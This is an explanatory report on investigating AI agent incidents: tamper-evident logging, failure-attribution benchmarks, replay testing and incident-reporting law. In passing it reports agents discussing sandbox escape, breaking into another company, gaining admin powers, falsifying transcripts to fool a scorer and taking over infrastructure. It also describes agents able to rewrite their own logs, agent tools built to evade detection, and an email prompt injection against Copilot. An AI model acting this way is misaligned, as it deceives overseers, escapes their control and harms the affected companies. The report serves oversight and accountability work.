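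An IETF working group had a draft of the protocol by September 2026. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging agents for access to websites, cites that draft. The protocol builds on an existing standard for signing web requests. A separate draft from June proposes a registry that would let websites find out who is behind a signature.

A valid signature shows which company's key signed the request, but if all the company's agents share that key, the website can't tell them apart. Signing is also voluntary, so a request without a signature could come from a person or from an agent whose operator never adopted the scheme.

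Network addresses are harder to fake than names. Some companies publish the addresses their agents use, and a website can check a visitor against the list. This method has limits, because some of the wiki agents used Tor or addresses from commercial cloud providers. Many of OpenAI's agents asked another service to open pages for them. In that case the website receives the service's address, and any signature on the agent's own request doesn't reach the website.

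A website can still look for agents by measuring how a visitor scrolls, clicks and types, and by checking technical details of the browser for signs of automation. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) sent six popular web agents to purpose-built test sites several times each, to see what traces they left and whether those traces stayed the same between visits. All the open-source agents contained features for avoiding detection, and two advertised this in their documentation. A site that can detect an agent's current version may therefore miss the next one.

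A detector's accuracy on a few known agents is also a poor guide to its accuracy on a real site, where most visitors may be people. Suppose a site has 100,000 visits a day, 500 of them from agents, and its detector catches 95% of agent visits but wrongly flags 1% of human visits. The detector would flag 475 agent visits and 995 human visits, so about two-thirds of the flagged visits would be human. Blocking all the flagged visitors would annoy many customers, and publishing their addresses as those of rogue agents would be worse.

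### How many agents, which model and whose?

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki posts appeared under 3,700 different self-given names, or about five posts per name. The number of agents could be well above or below 3,700, because an agent can change its name between posts, several agents can use the same name, and agents that only read the wiki left no name. Only the operator's records could show the true number.

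Public traces seldom identify the model either. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tests whether a website could infer it from a visitor's clicks and other actions. All the agents in a given experiment used the same browser software, so that differences between them came from the model. On a real website, visitors may also use different agent software, and the method isn't designed to distinguish the effects of the software from those of the model.

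As the wiki case shows, it is easier to identify the company behind an agent than the person or program that started it. Von Arx and colleagues could not tell whether the wiki agents' tasks were part of training or testing, or which team had launched them. An outsider could also plant false evidence by posting under a name like "OAIResearchMar26". Imitating one post would be trivial, but faking thousands that also match OpenAI's network traffic would take much more effort.

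Outsiders also mostly can't learn why the agents acted as they did, because the operator keeps the agents' written reasoning. Willison asks how the agents chose the same obscure wiki, and suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. Cable and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with agents having learned their habits over one or more training runs, but does not prove it. OpenAI could probably answer this question from its training records.

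### The cost of publishing the evidence

Publishing traces lets other people check the claims and find more sites, as Wiedermann-Möller did within hours, but it can also spread what the agents took. Swarm traces decoded links that contained Hugging Face's access keys and other sensitive data, so its released dataset leaves out all credentials, personal information and details of the company's infrastructure. It also leaves out the names of the link shorteners, and everything that wasn't decoded in case it contained something harmful. As a result, other researchers can study the scripts but can't easily repeat the collection to check whether it was complete.

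Von Arx and colleagues removed personal information from the wiki posts and left out ordinary users' edits. They host their own copy partly because the original site publishes every visitor's address. That record helped them investigate OpenAI, but it would also expose readers who visit out of curiosity.

Mistakes in published traces are difficult to correct once other people have copied the data. On the day the wiki study came out, Willison turned its data into a searchable database that anyone could download. If the researchers had left a password in the data or listed a real person as an agent, correcting their own site would not have corrected the copies.

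## How far can logs, and the conclusions drawn from them, be trusted?

Suppose the log of the nightly code check shows reviewer 17 deleting half of the billing file at 02:10:41. Somebody may have edited that entry since. Even if nobody did, the orchestrator may be at fault for giving reviewer 17 a bad instruction. Cryptography can do much to solve the problem of edited entries. Finding where a fault began is much harder, and the leading methods of 2026 still pick the wrong step nearly half the time on a standard set of failures.

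### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

Most agents keep their logs in a simple file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Operating systems protect their logs better by restricting which programs may write to the log folder. They can also make a file *append-only*, so that programs can add lines but can't change or remove old ones.

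The append-only setting can be switched off by an administrator, or by an agent that has gained an administrator's powers. OpenAI's agents gained such powers on the package service. It is therefore safer to send every entry immediately to a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Sending entries immediately matters a lot for short-lived agents, because if the system copies its logs once an hour, an agent that runs for 90 seconds could alter its whole log and finish before the next copy.

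The people who run the second machine can still edit the log, and they may work for the company under investigation. A hash chain makes such edits detectable.

### Three entries in a hash chain

Changing a single letter of a text completely changes its hash, or fingerprint, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash covers both the new event and the previous entry's hash:

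```
h1 = H(0000, event 1)
h2 = H(h1,   event 2)
h3 = H(h2,   event 3)
```

Here are three entries from reviewer 17's log, with short invented hashes (real ones usually have 64 characters).

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 02:10:31, reviewer 17 opens `billing.py` | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:10:41, reviewer 17 deletes lines 200 to 400 | 7c1e | a94d |
| 3 | 02:10:52, reviewer 17 reports "no problems found" | a94d | 3fb8 |

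If somebody later changes "reviewer 17" to "reviewer 18" in entry 2, an auditor who recalculates that entry's hash will get 51c0 instead of a94d and detect the change. The culprit could replace a94d with 51c0 in entry 2, but entry 3 would still list a94d as the previous hash. If the culprit updates that value too, entry 3's own hash changes from 3fb8 to, say, d207. Once that hash is also replaced, all three entries are consistent, and an auditor can't detect the change from the log alone.

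The auditor can still detect the alteration if someone kept a copy of 3fb8 where the culprit couldn't reach it, because the altered chain ends in d207. One copied hash protects every earlier entry. Entries added after the copy aren't protected until someone copies a later hash.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that applies this method to agents. For each action, the system records what the model proposed, which rules the proposal was checked against, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records which sources the agent had used, which software versions were running and who delegated the task.

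The delegation field is particularly useful for subagents because it contains the hash of the event in the parent's log that started the work. Anyone who later rewrote the orchestrator's spawn call would also break the link from the child's log.

After every 100 events, the recorder combines their hashes into a *Merkle tree*. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. An auditor can use seven other hashes to confirm that a particular event was in the batch, without seeing the other 99 events. The recorder can also encrypt each event with a separate key, so a company could show an auditor three events out of a thousand. The recorder publishes each batch's final hash on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, while the events stay private.

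Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. In the table below, a *fork* is a second version of the log with the same beginning, which a dishonest operator could show to a different auditor.

| Tampering | Caught by the hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With public copies too |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Editing an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
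| Changing the order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Making a fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain alone didn't detect changes to the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. These results mostly follow from the mathematics, so they confirm that the program works as designed but don't show how well it would withstand a skilled attacker.

The overhead is low. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds. At the prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

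If each of a company's 10,000 daily agent runs produced 20 events, the recorder would use about 100 MB of storage and incur $4.60 in fees a day. It would publish a hash every 43 seconds on average. Someone who took over the machine could still rewrite everything recorded since the last published hash, which might cover nearly half of a 90-second run. Publishing a hash after every ten events would shorten the average interval to about four seconds and raise the fees to $46 a day.

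Many companies wouldn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they suggest a timestamping service may be simpler if both sides have agreed to trust it. They did not test these alternatives. A public blockchain is most useful when two companies have a dispute and never agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

The researchers also compared ways of searching the log after an invented attack. A text search for the safety rule that had checked a harmful command returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct match. They wrote both the incidents and the searches, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real investigation.

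*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a similar recorder that seals its records and aims to capture what crossed the network, not only what the agent framework logged. Such protection still seems rare. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on tracing evidence and found little reporting of tamper-evident logs, so investigators will probably work mostly with ordinary files that somebody could have edited.

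### Missing events and false entries

A hash chain can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder. If reviewer 17 ran a script that contacted an outside server directly, entry 3 would still follow entry 2 with no visible gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Only an outside record, such as a network log, could reveal the missing event.

The order of events in a log can also mislead. When 40 reviewers write to one chain, the chain preserves the order in which the recorder received their events, which may differ from the order in which they happened. The Agent Flight Recorder can label events as simultaneous so that readers don't infer from their order that one caused another.

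A hash chain can show that a log entry has not been altered since it was stored, but not that the entry was true. Some agents in the Hugging Face case falsified results before the system stored them, so a hash chain would not have exposed the falsification. Similarly, an attacker who controls the machine that writes the log can write false entries.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log written by the operator's software to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. Investigators trust a flight recorder more because its manufacturer seals it and someone independent of the airline opens it. The paper proposes protected hardware that identifies which program is running and signs the result, so an outsider could check that nobody had replaced the logging software. Bindschaedler and colleagues say similar hardware could make a recorder harder for agents to bypass,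 but they haven't built it. Neither measure would stop an agent from passing a false result to a recorder that is working correctly.

Finally, a hash can't restore a lost record. If a company publishes the hashes but deletes the transcripts, an investigator can later prove that a log existed but not what it contained.

### The Who&When benchmark

Even a complete and unaltered log may not show clearly which agent was at fault. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that made a task fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer questions, often by searching the web. Of these failures, 126 came from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 came from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand.

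The test looks for the *decisive error*. Let Z be 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn failure into success:

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with *i*'s action at *t* corrected) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled these by discussion.

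Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. The results are averages over both kinds of system and over conditions with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
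| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for identifying the decisive step was barely better than guessing. On the longest logs, those with more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

The three methods did better at finding patterns. Across the Magentic-One failures, all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A company could therefore use such a tool to decide which kind of agent to improve, but it would be reckless to use the same evidence to assign blame in a single run.

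### Influence graphs and the results of 2026

In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Bakish, Dudai and colleagues have one AI agent turn the log into a graph before another looks for the error. The first agent groups steps into larger actions and notes what each received and produced. It then links actions where a later one reused earlier work in a way connected to the failure. A third component checks the graph against the log.

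The second agent starts at a suspicious action and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there, and it stops when no earlier action explains the failure.

With Anthropic's Opus 5 model, this method found the right step in 55.2% of the failures from algorithm-assembled teams. Most of the improvement since 2025 probably came from the model. Opus 5 scored 46.4% on those failures by reading the whole log without the graph, while GPT-4o had scored about 13%. The graph added about nine points. Structure helped the older Sonnet 4 more. Just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised its score from 20.6% to 48.4%.

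*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traces errors through a graph, but it divides a long log into segments and gives the model each segment with summaries of the others. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small program on a language model's internal activity as the model reads the log.

| Method | Who&When failures | Right agent | Right step |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
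| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods | all | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | algorithm-assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | algorithm-assembled teams | steps only | 45.4% |
| Jin and colleagues | Magentic-One | steps only | 33.3% |

Combining the two results from Bakish and colleagues gives about 47% of steps, somewhat below Deng and colleagues' figure, though the two teams used different models. More thorough searches also require more model use. *CoLFA* (November 2026), which presents a method that requires less, describes the gains from repeated investigation as limited relative to the extra use.

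Long logs remain difficult. Deng and colleagues found the right step only 17.2% of the time in logs with 33 to 130 steps. Logs from real incidents can be far longer, as in the Hugging Face case.

The benchmark also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. In the nightly code check, 40 reviewers work at once, and a random guess among the 41 agents would be right only 2.4% of the time. An accuracy of 72% on small teams that take turns is weak evidence of how well these methods would work with hundreds of parallel subagents.

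### Missing inputs and planted errors

Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not everything they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed for this reason. They collected 220 failures with full inputs, including each agent's instructions and the messages it had received. Their standard method found the right step 30% of the time when given the inputs and a description of the system, and 17% of the time without them.

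The task text is worth keeping, though many tracing tools omit it by default. Without it, an investigator may be unable to tell whether reviewer 17 misread its instructions or followed them exactly. But Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 90 studies of agent logs, caution that even a detailed log may lack the evidence needed for a particular conclusion.

Some newer tests avoid human judgment by planting an error at a known step, and scores on them look much better. On one of them, Who&When Pro, Jin and colleagues' method found the step with the error 91% of the time after training on other examples from the same benchmark.

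Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give reason to doubt such scores. They built a simple program that read each step's reasoning separately, so it could not check a claim against earlier steps. It still found 95–100% of the planted errors in the two Who&When Pro systems that record reasoning. In one of those systems, the planting method had removed all reasoning after the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

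Models trained on that system's answers had learned to rely on this accident. They scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 without this training started at 59% and lost only four points.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, showed the same weakness on natural failures, the ones agents make on their own. A program that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3%, but on natural failures it scored 20% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. Real incidents resemble natural failures more than planted ones, so an investigator should put little weight on a tool's score until somebody has tested the tool on natural failures.

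### Which mistake gets the blame?

The last agent to act often only reveals an error that an earlier agent made. Deng and colleagues describe a team of agents that had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table with the necessary information. At step 16, another agent misread it and left out *Demon Slayer*. The team's answer at step 19, five instead of six, only repeated that mistake, so the decisive error was at step 16.

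The first visible mistake isn't always the cause of a failure, because other agents can correct or absorb errors. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors that don't decide the outcome, including ones in tasks that succeeded.

Researchers also disagree about how to decide which agent is responsible for a failure, and two reasonable rules can lead to different answers from the same log. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Who&When's rule, the first agent is responsible because it made the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the task was still recoverable until the checker failed.

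The rule therefore has to suit the purpose. A developer who wants to prevent a repeat might learn more from the checker's failure, while somebody assessing damages may care more about who introduced the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that, for this reason, accepts several expert opinions.

Sometimes no single agent is at fault. MAST, a widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems, is based on 1,642 records of agents at work in seven frameworks, according to *MASIF*. MAST lists 14 types of failure, which Seyedghorban and colleagues summarise as flawed specifications, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking of the result.

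Reviewer 17's deletion could belong in any of these groups. The orchestrator may have told it to "remove unused code" without explaining that another program used the billing code. Reviewer 17 may have sent a warning that the orchestrator ignored. Or the company may have lacked a test to catch the deletion before it took effect. MAST helps an engineer decide whether to fix the instructions, the communication or the tests, but it doesn't identify a particular agent or step.

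*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 agent runs in which a badly specified plan hurt performance more than having no plan. When a subagent causes harm by following a bad plan, the fault may lie with the parent agent, or with the person who wrote the parent's instructions, even though every harmful action appears in the subagent's log.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

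The decisive-error rule depends on what would have happened if a step had been different, which an investigator can test by running the task again. The investigator restores the files, messages and model settings from just before the suspected step, replaces that step with a better one and lets the agents continue. If the task now succeeds, the suspected step is more likely to have caused the failure. *Dittany* (2026) describes a tool called DoVer that tests theories about blame in this way.

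Chen and colleagues kept a runnable copy of each system so that their method could test suspected causes of failure by replay. Replay raised the method's accuracy at identifying the responsible step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or roughly seven more of the 220 failures, but barely changed its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent.

A single replay is weak evidence because model output is partly random. If the original task succeeds in 40% of unchanged replays, one success after correcting the suspected step means very little, because it would happen 40% of the time even if the correction had no effect.

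The investigator needs to replay both the unchanged and the corrected run repeatedly. If four of ten unchanged replays succeed and nine of ten corrected ones do, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the correction only about 3% of the time. The method works poorly for rare failures. If the task normally fails once in 50 attempts, nearly all replays will succeed with or without the correction.

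To find the step that caused a failure, a method called FAMAS compares several attempts at the same task and looks for actions that tend to accompany failure. In results that Bakish and colleagues list, it found the right step in 41% of the Magentic-One failures when it was given the correct answer to the original question, but in only 24% of the failures by algorithm-assembled teams.

The agent's environment may also have changed since the original run. A website may show different text, or somebody may have repaired the damaged file. The provider may have updated the model without notice, a problem that *NovaFabric* emphasises. An investigator can replay saved responses from websites and tools instead of using live ones, but there will be no saved response if the corrected agent requests something the original agent never did.

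Replaying real actions can be dangerous too, because the agent might send another email or delete another file. The investigator would normally use a sandbox with copies of the affected systems, but the copies may behave differently from the originals. With 40 agents working in parallel, the investigator would also have to decide whether to replay the other 39, since the timing of their changes may have affected reviewer 17.

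### Is written reasoning evidence of motive?

An agent's written reasoning is often the only direct record of why it chose an action, as with the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case.

Xu and Gao measured how much the reasoning recorded in a log helps to locate an error by asking three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, to find planted errors in 311 logs. The models found the faulty step 56–59% of the time when the reasoning was included and 11–15% of the time when it wasn't. Rewording the reasoning at that step made almost no difference, so the models seem to have relied on its content rather than on particular phrases.

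This is strong evidence that reasoning helps to find a mistake, at least in one kind of system, but it doesn't show that the reasoning gives the true cause. The benchmark's makers planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and such an instruction may show up more clearly in the reasoning than an ordinary mistake would. The models also had to find only the faulty step, not explain why the agent went wrong.

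A model's reasoning is text it produces, like its answers, and may leave out something that influenced its action. Suppose reviewer 17 wrote that the deleted lines "look unused", but the billing file contained a comment with an instruction for agents to delete them. An investigator could replay the step 20 times with the comment and 20 times without it. If reviewer 17 deleted the lines 18 times with the comment and once without, the comment was very probably a cause, even though it didn't appear in the reasoning. If the counts were 18 and 17, the comment probably made little difference.

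The investigator may have no record of the agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of the Agent Flight Recorder because its form varies between models, it can contain private information, and some providers may forbid customers from storing it. A company using the recorder would have good evidence of what reviewer 17 did and who gave it the task, but would need a separate log for the reasons it gave.

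## What must be recorded and reported after an agent incident, and to whom?

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to keep an agent's reasoning, and for how long. The EU, California and New York have passed laws setting some minimum duties, but as of December 2026 the EU's logging rules and New York's law have not taken effect. The laws also apply to AI systems and models as a whole, so a company could comply and still be unable to identify which of its subagents caused harm.

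### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation for tracing an accident back through a chain of causes, from a pilot's last mistake to the airline's practices. It distinguishes three kinds of cause in agent incidents. *System factors* are the same in every run, such as the model's training, its standing instructions and the code around it. *Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and whatever the agent read. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

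Several causes could explain why reviewer 17 deleted half of the billing file, and each needs different records to test it.

| Possible cause | Kind | Records that would test it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| the `reviewer` definition told agents to remove "unused" code without explaining the word | system | the definition file and its earlier versions |
| an engineer had changed the orchestrator's code the day before | system | change logs |
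| a comment in the file contained an instruction to delete the lines | contextual | everything reviewer 17 read |
| a search tool failed to list another program that used the code | contextual | the tool's version, settings and error messages |
| reviewer 17 found the other program and ignored it | cognitive | the transcript, with the written reasoning |

These causes can combine. According to Ezell and colleagues, an agent's reasoning and actions, along with their timestamps and identifiers, can be relevant to all three kinds of cause, while information about tools is relevant only to context. So if a company can keep only one record of each run, the full transcript is the best choice.

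When an orchestrator uses subagents, one agent's cognitive error can become a contextual factor for the next. The investigator therefore also needs the orchestrator's transcript, and a parent link to find that transcript. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing timestamps and session identifiers with the logs but don't list parent links. A company with many subagents should store those as well.

A flaw called EchoLeak shows how little outsiders can learn without access to an agent's records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public notices explain what could happen, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for the user's request or recognised it as suspicious and followed it anyway. Those two faults might need different repairs.

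Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report normally contain the exact model version, the agent's tools and their permissions, and a redacted log. The company would keep the full inputs and outputs, the credentials the agent used, and the state of each tool before and after the run, and give them to investigators on request. In a severe case, investigators might also need access to the same model version so they could run it again.

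Existing public databases contain almost none of this. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD rely on news articles. They are useful for counting incidents by type, but not for working out which instruction a subagent followed.

### The EU's AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, which are those used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit checks, or as safety components of regulated products. A system's *provider* is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under the company's own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

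According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The records must help to identify risks and let the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act specifies minimum contents, including the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. A recruitment system could therefore record that it ranked 300 applicants without recording which subagent ranked each one, and its provider could argue that this was enough for the system's purpose.

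The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the same minimum for deployers, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

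Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

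Working out which agent did what can easily take longer than 15 days. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so a provider that has only partly reconstructed which agents started which others must still meet the deadline. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

Article 73's duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

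Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to track, document and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to Ezell and colleagues, the third draft of the EU's code of practice asked developers to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". That is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a record of which agent started which, but a developer that hadn't logged each agent's parent could truthfully say that it couldn't reconstruct one.

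### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. A company that merely runs agents on somebody else's model has no duties under it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, if someone dies or is injured
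- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds
- loss of control over a model, if someone dies or is injured
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such deception

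The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The attack on Hugging Face would probably not fall into the first three categories, since nobody has reported any injuries or damage near $1 billion. The fourth might apply, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts to deceive a scorer, in a test of hacking rather than honesty. But a lawyer for the company could argue that small falsifications aimed at a test score didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report that hundreds of agents broke into another company.

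A report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's public records law, although the Office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for a report.

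The main difference is how quickly developers must report. They have 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can also write more detailed rules, which could require information about individual agent runs.

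| Rule | Who is bound | What triggers a report | Deadline | Are records of each agent run required? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| EU, high-risk systems | the provider; the deployer must alert the provider and authorities | a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | no, only logs suited to the system's purpose |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | the model's developer | a serious incident | without undue delay | not expressly |
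| California, SB 53 | frontier developers | a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | no |
| New York, RAISE Act | frontier developers | a critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | no |

### One email, three companies and a deleted sandbox

Suppose a recruitment company in Spain introduces a new screening system in January 2028, after the EU's logging rules have begun to apply. The company built the system itself on an American developer's model and runs it on a cloud provider's machines. For each applicant, an orchestrator spawns a subagent in its own sandbox. On 1 March, a subagent emails one applicant's medical history to her current employer, who dismisses her. The subagent runs for 90 seconds, and then the software deletes the sandbox.

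The applicant complains to the recruitment company on 10 April, 40 days later.

| Who holds it | What it could show | Likely state on 10 April | Must the holder keep it? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Recruitment company | the spawn call, the task, the email and perhaps the transcript | the basic log should exist | yes, automatic logs under its control, for six months |
| Model developer | the text the subagent read and wrote | gone, if the developer deletes it after 30 days | the EU sets no fixed period for this text |
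| Cloud provider | when the sandbox started and stopped, and its network connections | depends on the contract and settings | the AI Act sets no period |
| Nobody | the sandbox's files and any script the subagent wrote | gone since 1 March | no |

Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the company is both provider and deployer. Sending out the medical history probably breached the applicant's right to data protection, which would make this a serious incident. The company would then have until 25 April to report it to the Spanish authority. The authority would have to inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and those bodies could request the documents they needed. Data protection law sets a separate, shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a leak of personal data.

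The Spanish authority can demand the recruitment company's records. With the orchestrator's and email system's logs, an investigator could probably identify the subagent and its task. The logs may not show why the subagent sent the email, because the law requires a log of relevant events but doesn't clearly require a transcript. Without a transcript, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the subagent misunderstood an instruction to "check references" or obeyed hidden text in an attached document.

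The next place to look for records is the model developer. If its model is among the most capable, the AI Office can request documents about it, but this helps little if the developer has already deleted the conversation. California and New York laws would require nothing, because one dismissal is far below their thresholds.

Renting out machines does not by itself give the cloud provider a logging duty under the AI Act. The recruitment company could request the provider's records under their contract, and a court could order the provider to produce them. The records would confirm that the sandbox existed and sent data at the relevant time, but not what the subagent had read.

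Deleting the sandbox was probably lawful. Article 73 restricts changes to the system during an investigation, and the company's software deleted the sandbox routinely, weeks before anybody knew of the harm. The company could have avoided the problem by saving the transcript and any changed files first.

Small changes to the facts alter who can demand the records. If the model developer had also built the recruitment system, the AI Office would supervise that system instead of the Spanish authority. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to retain data. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to cooperate. However, a retention order issued on 11 April would not recover a file deleted on 1 March.

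If the recruitment company had used agents that the developer hosted, the transcripts might exist only on the developer's servers. The company could argue that the transcripts were not under its control. If one of the reviewers in the nightly code check had leaked the same medical history, the EU's high-risk rules would probably not apply, because checking code isn't one of the listed purposes.

New York's lawmakers considered part of the problem of divided records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a December 2025 memorandum in which Hochul wrote that if an unconnected company has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This is fair to the developer, but it doesn't require the other company to supply the missing information.

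The injured applicant has the weakest position. None of the AI reporting duties in the table above requires a company to send her the report or the logs. According to IRMI, New York's law also gives private individuals no right to sue and leaves lawsuits to the state's attorney general.

### The terms on which METR and Redwood worked

Independent researchers have no general right to see an AI company's transcripts, so their access depends on an invitation. The best-documented example is the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the attack on Hugging Face. Besides the absence of payment, METR describes these terms:

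- **Dates.** OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July.
- **Questions.** The researchers answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat and the agents' later takeover of its infrastructure were outside the scope.
- **Publication.** METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public.
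- **Quotations.** METR's private report contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

METR calls the exercise an "excellent precedent", with good reason. OpenAI let the researchers in while its own investigation was still under way and gave them unredacted transcripts. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, first after they questioned how it had selected the data and then after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. A company that wanted only a favourable report could have stopped after the first visit. METR also published the terms, so readers can judge how much weight to give its findings.

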